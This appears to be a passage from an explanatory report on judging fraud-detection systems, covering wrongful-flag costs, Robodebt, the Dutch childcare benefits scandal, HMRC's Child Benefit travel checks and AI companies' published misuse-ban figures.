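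Deterrence is even harder to measure, because someone who decides not to commit fraud leaves no claim to examine. In year one, CMS counted $11.1 million in savings from providers who stopped billing after it introduced new payment controls. In year two, it thought the system was still deterring fraud but gave no dollar value, because it was also rechecking every provider's enrolment and working with police and prosecutors, and it could not tell which of these efforts had changed people's behaviour. CMS was right to leave the amount out, even though the true value was probably above zero.

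Successful deterrence can make a system look worse. Suppose wrongful claims fall from 10,000 to 5,000 a year because word spreads about the invented agency's model. With the same recall, the model catches 4,000 instead of 8,000, and the confirmed amount falls from $40 million to $20 million. An official who watches only that total would conclude the model is failing. Random samples of all claims would show that the base rate had halved, from 1% to 0.5%, and a comparison with a similar programme that had no model would help to show why it fell.

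### When budgets depend on the total

GAO's warning about tying pay or budgets to a single fraud measure applies especially to identified savings, because staff can increase them without saving more money, for example by acting slowly. If a sham clinic bills $100,000 a month, an investigator who stops it after one month identifies $100,000 in overpayments. One who waits a year identifies $1.2 million, which counts as 12 times the savings, but if Medicare recovers 15% of that money, it loses over $1 million.

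Another way is to value cases generously. The contractor that turned $4,000 of overpayments into $630,000 of savings may have acted in good faith, since it was trying to refer the case quickly and CMS had set no standard method. But a contractor whose next contract depended on the total would have little reason to ask for a stricter method. Staff would have the same incentive to credit a new system with cases they had already found, as happened with the $981,000.

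Rewarding only recovered money would create the opposite problem, which CMS described, of investigators preferring solvent clinics with minor billing errors to criminals who have hidden the proceeds. It could also lead them to demand repayment from people who are easy to find and unlikely to appeal, whether or not they owe anything.

An agency can reduce these incentives by having someone outside the fraud unit calculate the savings, and by subtracting the savings from any case that is later overturned. If bonuses depend on the result, it should pay them only after appeals have finished. It should also report how long each fraud lasted before anyone stopped it, because an investigator who lets a clinic's fraud continue for a year to make the case bigger would then look worse.

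## Counting the cost of wrongful flags

A savings figure can allow for failed recoveries, double counting and the agency's own expenses but still omit the harm to people the system wrongly flagged. Claimants bear most of that harm, so the agency never has to record it in its accounts.

### Who bears each cost

| Cost | Who bears it | Does it reach the agency's accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time on reviews | The agency | Yes, at once |
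| Delayed payments | The claimant, then anyone the claimant owes | No, and unpaid money can look like a saving |
| Debts wrongly claimed | The claimant | As money owed to the agency, until someone cancels them |
| A lost home or job | The claimant's family, then local services | Rarely |
| Illness | The claimant's family, then the health service | Rarely |
| Litigation | Both sides | Years later, if the claimant sues |
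| Compensation | Taxpayers | Years later, often from another budget |
| Lost trust | Claimants and the government as a whole | No |

Some of these harms even reduce an agency's spending, as when someone who qualifies for a benefit is too frightened to claim it. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for an inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, argues that the scheme made people less willing to trust and use government services.

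### When it is worth acting on a flag

Let p be the probability that a flagged person did something wrong, B the benefit of acting against a guilty person and C the cost of acting against an innocent one. On average, acting on the flag gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

If acting on a wrong flag does as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, the agency should be more than 50% sure that a flag is correct before acting on it. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should be more than 90% sure.

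Suppose the invented agency gains £2,000 from each real case, spends £50 reviewing each flag, and does £600 of harm whenever it suspends an honest claimant's payments. Suspending payments is then worthwhile only if the chance that the flag is right is above about 23% (600/2,600). Only 13.9% of the agency's flags are right, so it should not suspend everyone it flags. A review costs £50 whether or not the claimant is honest, so reviews pay for themselves if more than 2.5% of flags are right (50/2,000).

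| Policy | Gain from real cases | Cost of reviews | Harm to honest claimants | Net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspend everyone flagged, then review | £16.0m | £2.9m | £29.7m | −£16.6m |
| Review first, with no suspension | £16.0m | £2.9m | £0 | +£13.1m |
| Halve the wrong flags, but still suspend everyone | £16.0m | £1.6m | £14.9m | −£0.5m |

The action tied to a flag can therefore matter more than the model. Halving wrong flags would be a big technical achievement, but an agency that did so would still do slightly more harm than good if it kept suspending everyone it flagged. If it kept the old model and stopped the suspensions, the overall result would improve by £29.7 million. But the agency's own accounts would show a gain of £13.1 million under either of the first two policies, because they omit the harm to claimants.

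The second policy looks this good partly because the calculation assumes that no money is lost during the review. If the agency instead loses half of the £2,000 in each real case while it investigates, reviewing first gains only £5.1 million. Suspending payments immediately would save an extra £1,000 per real case, so it is worthwhile only when more than 600/1,600, or 37.5%, of flags are right. The 7,500 high-scoring flags meet this threshold because half of them are right, but the other 50,000 do not, because only 8.5% are. Suspending only the high-scoring group would add £1.5 million to the agency's net gain.

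C is the hardest number to estimate. An average of £600 may reflect mild inconvenience for most people and disaster for a few. If one wrongful suspension in 100 leads to an eviction that costs the family and the council a combined £30,000, evictions alone account for £300 of the average. A survey of claimants could easily miss these cases, since people who have lost their homes are hard to reach.

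An agency can use the rule to judge whether an action does more good than harm, but the rule can't make the action lawful. An agency that wants to record someone as a fraudster needs the evidence the law requires, whatever the sums involved.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and did not use machine learning, shows what can happen when a government takes severe action on weak evidence. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's banking and insurance regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual income evenly across the year.

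Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and correctly claims benefits for the other 13. The annual income is A$13,000, so averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including those without any pay. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the calculation produces an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits and a total debt of A$2,600, even though the person owes nothing.

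*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't have stable earnings. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Income averaging was also inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

According to *Accountability and justice*, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

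The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme had faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Former prime minister Scott Morrison testified that he had been told averaging was established practice, but the commission rejected that evidence as untrue, according to the Goulburn Post. In the preface to her report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

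In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's main finding, that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission recommended that the authorities consider criminal or civil action against several people, whom it did not name publicly. It had heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices, a loss that no compensation total can meaningfully include.

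In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$112 million and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The settlement did not take account of what the commission later uncovered. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that the government planned to exempt the payments from tax and expected victims to receive them before the end of 2026. Parliament passed the bill that month, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

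SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure probably includes the cancelled debts, since they and the two settlements add up to A$2.39 billion. If so, most of it is money the government was never entitled to, and cancelling an uncollected debt that nobody owed costs nothing. The A$1.73 billion in cancelled debts should never have counted as an asset. The settlements are a real expense, as are the staff, debt collectors and lawyers who worked on the scheme for four years.

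### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of working parents as fraudsters after minor paperwork errors, such as sending documents late, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). It used risk profiles to help decide whom to check, and DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor.

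The profiles put families under scrutiny, but the recovery rules caused much of the harm. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a case in which the tax office decided that a mother had committed fraud, stopped all her benefits and ordered the couple to repay everything they had received for childcare. It demanded €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000 as the couple fell behind, and their two daughters went into care.

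All-or-nothing recovery makes C very large. An innocent family that has to repay €30,000 loses at least as much as the state gains from a guilty one, so the tax office needed to be more than 50% sure of fraud before demanding the money. Once penalties and the effects on the children are included, it needed to be much surer than that, and a late document is not nearly enough evidence.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister in charge of redress, lists the signs that officials were biased against a parent:

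- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They asked for too many documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

The tax office argued for years that the law obliged it to reclaim the full amount, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that parents had suffered an "unparalleled wrong" and held ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges partly responsible, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and justice"), the report of a second inquiry, examined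 fraud policy more widely. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that the inquiry found that public bodies had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection.

Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Nobody knows how many would have stayed at home without the scandal, because some families had other serious problems. The government had promised to review these cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government was not doing so for now.

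The bill for redress is enormous. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament, gives these figures:

| | Amount or number |
|---|---:|
| Spent by the end of 2025 | €6.9bn |
| Maximum expected for the whole operation | €11.6bn |
| Recognised parents, end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Average payment after a full assessment | about €40,400 |
| Children recognised as affected | 122,715 |
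| Full-time staff at the redress agency, January 2025 | 2,320 |

The full €11.6 billion would come to about €265,000 per recognised parent, although it also covers children, former partners, debts and staff. The money comes from the general budget, so it would never appear in a fraud unit's accounts. In October, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported a budget of close to €12 billion and 44,000 recognised parents out of about 70,000 applicants.

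Redress has also been slow. By the end of 2025, judges had set the redress agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The government aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. A foundation that handles many of the larger claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

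Even the €11.6 billion may not be the final figure. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled, in one mother's case, that the state had also acted unlawfully towards her children. The court found that the state could have foreseen the harm from reclaiming the benefit for years (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The recognised children have received about €7,000 each on average, so the cost could rise a great deal if other courts award them more.

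### Why appeals undercount errors

An agency can easily mistake a small number of successful appeals for proof that it makes few errors. To win an appeal, people have to learn of the decision, understand it, meet a deadline and find the right documents, which may be years old. Some pay a small debt they don't owe because disputing it isn't worth the time.

Suppose the invented agency suspends everyone it flags. One in ten of the 49,500 honest claimants appeals, and four in five of those win. The agency then reverses 3,960 of its 57,500 suspensions, or 7%. An official could truthfully say that 93% of the suspensions stood, although 86% of all the suspensions were wrong. Most of Michigan's unappealed fraud findings also turned out to be wrong when the state reviewed them.

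The number of successful appeals also depends on how tribunals read the law. As long as Dutch courts accepted full recovery, a parent's defeat showed only that the court agreed with the tax office's rule. In Australia, by contrast, many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A ruling on one person's debt doesn't stop an agency from calculating the next person's debt in the same way.

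The Dutch redress operation gives an idea of how many errors officials find when they recheck every case. Every applicant gets a quick check and then a full assessment, whether or not they complain. In the full assessment, officials recognised 14,805 parents whom they had turned down in the quick check, about a third of all recognised parents. If the quick check had been final, many of them might never have challenged it.

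Support makes a difference too. Almost 14,000 parents objected after the full assessment went against them, roughly half of those refused. They could get free legal help, and the scandal was front-page news. Few people accused by an ordinary fraud system have either advantage. (Only 92 of these parents had won recognition through an objection by March 2026, but thousands of objections were still open.)

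The number of successful appeals is therefore best treated as a minimum count of errors. To estimate the true number, an agency should reinvestigate a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

### Whether reviewers defer to scores

The £13.1 million gain from reviewing flags first assumes that reviewers clear every honest claimant. If they trusted the software too much, and upheld 90% of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones, the agency would gain £14.4 million from real cases, spend £2.9 million on reviews and harm 24,750 honest people. At £600 each, that harm would cost £14.9 million, so the policy would lose £3.3 million overall. If reviewers instead worked independently, and upheld 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, the policy would produce a net gain of £8.4 million.

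*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that people making decisions under pressure will predictably rely too heavily on risk scores, and that agencies should design their systems with this in mind. The experience of Michigan's investigators and some British police officers partly supports this. But staff can also give a score too little weight, as in Senegal, where tax inspectors were less likely to carry out audits that an algorithm had chosen.

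Incentives and habit may explain the difference. Disagreeing with the system may have meant extra work in Michigan, whereas Senegal's inspectors were used to choosing their own cases. But none of these examples isolates the effect of the score.

An agency can test directly whether reviewers defer to the score. It could take 400 claims it knows are honest, give half of them a false high score and mix all 400 into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers wrongly find fraud in 60 of the 200 claims with a high score and 10 of the 200 without one, the score has raised their error rate from 5% to 30%. The agency must make sure that these claimants keep getting paid.

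### Why error rates should be published by group

An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority. Suppose 99,000 of the invented agency's 990,000 honest claimants have dual nationality, and the system wrongly flags 14,850 of them, or 15%. It wrongly flags 34,650 of the other 891,000, or 3.9%. The overall false positive rate is still 5%, but an honest dual national is almost four times as likely as any other honest claimant to face an investigation.

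The Dutch tax office admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they were dual nationals, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). If the office had regularly published its checks and errors by nationality, outsiders could have challenged the practice much earlier. Checking one group more often turns up more mistakes in that group, which can seem to justify the policy.

The agency should publish both the false positive rate and the precision for each group, because a group can fare worse on one measure and better on the other, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check. It should also publish the number of people behind each percentage, since a gap based on ten cases may be due to chance.

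The Dutch case shows how officials can misuse a record of nationality, so it is reasonable to object to an agency having to collect sensitive data. But the people who choose or review cases don't need to see that data. A national statistics office could match the agency's decisions with its own records and publish only the totals.

### The cost of missing fraud or being too lenient

Missed fraud also has victims. A thief who diverts someone's pension leaves that person without money, and a sham clinic uses up funds that could have paid for treatment. The invented agency misses 2,000 wrongful claims, which cost £4 million at £2,000 each. If it never acted on a flag, it would not harm honest claimants, but it would also lose the £16 million from the cases it now catches.

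The cost rule allows for this through B. If a company could take £100,000 before a review ends, and a wrongful suspension would cost it £5,000, the agency should suspend payments once the probability of fraud exceeds about 5%. This is why Medicare was probably right to suspend payments quickly in the $4 billion catheter scheme. The threshold should be higher for a family that depends on a weekly benefit, because the possible loss to the state is small and a missed payment can do serious harm. In each case, officials should count only the loss their action would prevent, not the total cost of fraud to the country.

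Slow reviews also harm honest claimants if the agency withholds payment until the review is finished, because the effect is the same as a suspension.

Being too lenient can also be expensive, as the Dutch redress operation may show. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the ministry had assumed that the tax office stopped these parents' benefits without first writing to them. Its own records indicated that letters had been sent, but politicians blocked the use of those records because they feared seeming unfair to parents again. At €30,000 or more each, the payments to these 20,000 parents would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden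 toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that the mistakes delayed help for real victims.

In her July letter, Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge of redress, called this account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied, and that a parent could qualify as a victim for several reasons at once. She said officials would have to repeat every assessment to find out how many parents were wrongly compensated, and that doing so would be impractical and cause great distress.

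A letter doesn't settle any individual case, but the government could estimate how many payments were mistaken without repeating every assessment. If independent assessors re-examined 400 cases chosen at random, they could estimate the share of mistaken payments to within about five percentage points. Some of those parents would have to tell their story again, which would be a burden, but the government could guarantee that nobody in the sample would have to repay anything.

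## One case from pilot to audit: Britain's Child Benefit travel checks

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, began stopping Child Benefit for families who, according to flight records, had left the country and not returned. By the end of October it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, most of whom still lived in Britain and were entitled to the money. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the scheme in unusual detail, so outsiders can apply nearly all the earlier tests to it.

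The scheme used data matching, not a trained model. Computers compared a list of claimants with a list of air passengers, and HMRC staff decided whether to suspend each payment.

### The idea and the pilot

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. If the family emigrates without telling anyone, the payments can continue for years. HMRC's older checks mostly found people who had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving, so the Home Office's passenger records offered a new way to find those who had not.

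The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 from this list for reasons such as death or a government posting overseas. Experienced staff then searched payroll records and removed another 527 who seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

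HMRC judged 2,245 of them ineligible, which is 61% of the enquiries it opened, or 54% of the 4,183 matches it had before the payroll check. Its other Child Benefit checks had a success rate of about 50%.

Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough base rate. At least 1.1% of claimants were ineligible (2,245 of 200,000), and the travel data wrongly matched about 1% of the eligible ones. Because these rates are so close, nearly half the matches were wrong. If 1.1% of all Child Benefit went to people who had left the country, that would be about £150 million a year, more than half of the £270 million that HMRC estimates it loses to all Child Benefit fraud and error. That is possible, since emigration is a leading cause of these losses, but it is also a reason to wonder whether all 2,245 had left, especially since HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply.

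The early publicity slightly overstated the pilot's results. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reported that the pilot had removed 2,600 people and stopped £17 million in wrong payments, but the auditors' figures are 2,245 and £15 million. Successful appeals probably explain the difference. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, which would reduce 2,600 to 2,236, close to the auditors' count.

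The pilot did not measure recall, because HMRC opened enquiries only into matches. The data covered only flights, so the pilot would have missed a family that emigrated by ferry.

### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC's operational staff, analysts and policy staff moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after the payment had stopped. HMRC had planned to use experienced investigators, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

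At the same workshop, HMRC lengthened the form for trips to most European countries from the pilot's 14 questions to 73. It did not test the new form or show it to its customer service specialists.

The Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and found out only after the rollout began, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. The system was now flagging different people, but HMRC could not tell that from the number of flags alone.

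A cross-government board approved the wider use of the data that summer, based on the pilot. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes it was planning, and the rules did not require it to. The board has since told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout.

### Unused bookings and returns through Dublin

Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before departure, so the records show who intended to travel. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals were not available on the systems the Home Office used to share data.

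A booking could therefore look like an emigration. *'Deeply troubling'*, an article by The Detail, the Northern Irish news site that exposed the problem, describes a woman who had booked a flight to Norway for a wedding that never took place. Another woman was in intensive care with sepsis on the day she supposedly left. HMRC told a mother in Yorkshire that she had moved to Spain, although she had no passport and had never been there.

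A return journey could also go unrecorded. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother who flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin, where flights are often cheaper. The Irish land border has no passport checks, so the Home Office had a record of her departure but not her return. The same thing could happen to anyone who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.

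In Northern Ireland the matches were mostly wrong. Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, states that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there were eligible, a precision of about 10%. Those 744 were only about 5% of all the eligible families whose payments HMRC stopped, so most of the wrongful flags were in the rest of the UK.

### Why the published error rate kept moving

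Within a few months, officials, journalists and auditors had published five very different percentages.

| Figure | What it measures | Date | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 46% | Pilot matches found eligible or removed by the payroll check (1,938 of 4,183) | 2024 pilot | 0 |
| 4% | Enquiries in which HMRC had found the claimant ineligible (1,019 of 23,794) | 30 November 2025 | 7,781 |
| 63% | Enquiries in which HMRC had confirmed eligibility (14,994 of 23,794) | 30 November 2025 | 7,781 |
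| 71% | Enquiries after which payments had resumed (17,048 of 23,794) | End of December 2025 | 5,637 |
| 59% | Enquiries found eligible or cleared by the payroll check (14,156 of 23,794) | April 2026 | 628 |

The November figures come from a minister's answer to Parliament, *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025). *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (PublicTechnology, 2026) gives the December count, and Tomlinson's reply to a later question, also titled *Child Benefit* (2026), gives the number still open. The other two percentages come from the National Audit Office.

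The 4% and 63% figures cover the same 23,794 enquiries on the same day. HMRC had proved its suspicions right in 4% of them and wrong in 63%. That total includes 7,781 enquiries that were still open because the claimant had not yet sent evidence. Treating 4% as the scheme's success rate assumes that every open case would turn out to be innocent.

Innocent cases tended to close first, because a family in Leeds that loses its Child Benefit is likely to telephone at once, while a family that has moved to Spain may never see the letter. According to the corrected monthly figures in Marks's letter, about 10,000 cases were open at the end of December. By the end of February all but about 500 of them had closed, and roughly nine in ten of those decisions went against the claimant.

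The fall from 71% to 59% has a different cause. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a letter in which HMRC admitted that its earlier counts included cases staff had assessed but never opened. The corrected number of eligible claimants at the end of December is about 12,800 rather than 17,048, which makes the share 54% rather than 71%. On the corrected figures, the share rose from about 45% in November to about 60% in July 2026.

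The mistake eventually became clear because HMRC's latest count is higher than the November figures allowed. Even if all 7,781 cases open in November had proved ineligible, the total would have been 8,800, or 37% of enquiries. The latest count is about 9,300, or 39%.

Even the 59% could be too high or too low. HMRC counts people who never replied as ineligible, and the published breakdown does not separate them from people whose evidence showed they had left. Not replying is stronger evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Michigan, because these claimants had stopped receiving money and would probably have noticed. But the mother in Yorkshire thought her letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive. HMRC also began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have been abroad.

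### Why the pilot did not predict the rollout

Tomlinson told Parliament that the rollout's data were "not comparable with the pilot", which remained HMRC's best assessment of the method. He was right that the two were not comparable, but HMRC changed the process after the pilot, so the pilot could not show how well the new process would work.

The missing payroll check explains much of the harm. When HMRC ran a simpler version of the check in October and November, it cleared 5,327 families, about 38% of the eligible families whose payments had stopped. The check would not have protected most of the others, because payroll records do not cover, for example, people who are self-employed or live on benefits.

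However, the check cannot explain why the matches themselves were less accurate, because the auditors included families cleared by payroll records in their totals for both stages and the ineligible share still fell from 54% to 38%. HMRC attributes the fall to making eligibility easier to prove, by accepting telephone calls and using a more lenient payroll check. That would account for the whole fall only if HMRC had cleared about 3,500 ineligible families. HMRC could test this by reinvestigating a few hundred randomly chosen families it had cleared.

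The five-year search is another likely cause. A father from Staines received a letter in October 2025 about a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. A search of the previous 12 months would not have found that trip.

A pilot can also be too small to reveal problems in a minority of cases. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, gave this explanation for Northern Ireland, where he thought the pilot had probably examined only about 140 cases. But if 90% of the flags in a sample of 140 are wrong, the margin of error is only about five percentage points. So 140 cases should have been enough to reveal the problem if someone looked at Northern Ireland separately, unless the payroll check had already removed most of the wrong flags.

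HMRC also expanded too quickly to learn from its first cases. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and about 22,000 in the next seven. Claimants had a month to reply, so most letters had gone out before HMRC could know how the early cases would end. It noticed the problem in mid-October, but opened almost 10,000 enquiries in the two weeks beginning 13 October. If it had waited for the first 2,000 cases to close, more than nine-tenths of the families would have kept their payments in the meantime.

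### Testing the £60 million

HMRC forecast from the pilot that the travel checks would save £366 million over five years. With some smaller checks included, it forecast savings of £389 million for £28 million in costs, a return of about 14:1. The government normally expects at least 3:1 from work of this kind.

HMRC assumed first-year savings of £128 million from 20,475 ineligible claims. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million from about 9,500. Both work out at roughly £6,300 per claim, so the savings fell short entirely because HMRC found fewer ineligible claims. At the pilot's success rate, it would have found about 12,800 from 23,794 enquiries. Stopping early therefore accounts for about 7,700 of the shortfall in claims, and the lower success rate accounts for the other 3,300 or so.

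The average family receives about £1,900 a year, so £6,300 is more than three years of payments. The £60 million is a gross figure and seems to be mostly money that HMRC expects it would otherwise have paid in later years. Like Medicare's projections, it depends on how long the payments would have continued. One year's payments to 9,300 ineligible families would total about £18 million.

HMRC had not worked out the rollout's actual cost when the auditors reported. If it spent a fifth of the £28 million, or £5.6 million, the return would be about 11:1 on savings of £60 million and about 3:1 on £18 million. The checks probably saved more than they cost, but the extra work of correcting mistakes would reduce either return.

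HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout, almost one for every enquiry it opened. It also had to set up a dedicated telephone team and train its temporary staff to do the payroll check after all.

### What families lost

Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden". Many had to find bank statements, school letters and medical records while their payments were stopped. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families waited on average. It had settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, so about 1,000 families waited into 2026.

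The National Audit Office's summary of its findings refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants who lost payments without warning. That seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also stopped. Including them, the total is about 14,000.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 23p for each eligible family whose benefit it had suspended. HMRC pointed to the low numbers of complaints and payments, but people had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many families suffered.

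If the average harm were £600, the amount assumed for the invented agency, the total would be about £8.5 million. That is well below even the lower estimate of savings, so HMRC was probably right to investigate. Stopping the payments first is much harder to justify. HMRC thought the pilot's high success rate supported this, but giving everyone a month's notice would have cost only about £160 per ineligible family, or £1.5 million in total. HMRC could have tried to recover that money.

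### The auditors' verdict and the second rollout

The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had found an innovative way to tackle a major source of loss and had made significant savings, but had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to. It blamed weak governance, noting that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that staff made important decisions without formally assessing the risks. The auditors credited HMRC with changing the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, and urged it to keep trying new methods. Their assessment seems fair, since most of the damage came from decisions HMRC could have avoided while still using the travel data.

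HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It now searches payroll records first and gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It has shortened the forms, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic. It also removes cases where the child was born after the supposed absence.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed enquiries, the claimant was ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and presents it as a sign that the checks still find many ineligible claims. But the payroll check now removes people before an enquiry begins. The ineligible share in the first rollout was also about 49% if we exclude the 5,327 families that the payroll check cleared. So there is no evidence yet that the new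 enquiries are better targeted, beyond the effect of restoring that check. Five-sixths of them are still open, so the share could change a lot, as it did in the first rollout. The clearer improvement is that families can now reply before they lose any money.

HMRC's estimate of Child Benefit fraud and error was still £270 million in 2025–26, and Marks does not expect the checks to affect it until the accounts for 2027–28. He also expects the five-year savings to be lower than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to look for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against flagging people who were away before their claim began. Because searching over a longer period may have caused many of the first rollout's errors, HMRC should test it on a few hundred claimants and wait for nearly all of those cases to close before using it on thousands.

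## Judging AI companies' claims to catch misuse

Outsiders could test HMRC's travel checks because a public auditor published the counts at each stage. AI companies also run systems to detect people using chatbots for fraud, hacking, propaganda or violence, but most public information about the results comes from the companies themselves. The earlier tests still apply, but they are harder to carry out because serious misuse is probably much rarer than benefit fraud and the evidence consists of private conversations.

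### Threat reports and ban counts

The most detailed publications are threat reports, which are case studies of people or groups whose accounts a company has closed. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published several such reports this year, including *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and Google has published similar case studies about its Gemini models.

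Anthropic warns that the cases in its report are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, not typical examples, so readers cannot reliably use the report to estimate how common misuse is or how much of it the company catches.

Anthropic also publishes totals every six months. The latest are in Anthropic (2026), and the earlier ones are in previous versions of the same page, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

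| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026 the company banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them, but the figures don't show which.

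They also do not show what the 11.4 million accounts had done. Anthropic can ban someone for breaking its usage policy or its commercial terms, or for using Claude in a country it does not serve. Someone banned only for their location therefore counts the same as a hacker. One spammer can also open thousands of accounts, so the number of people banned may be smaller than the number of accounts.

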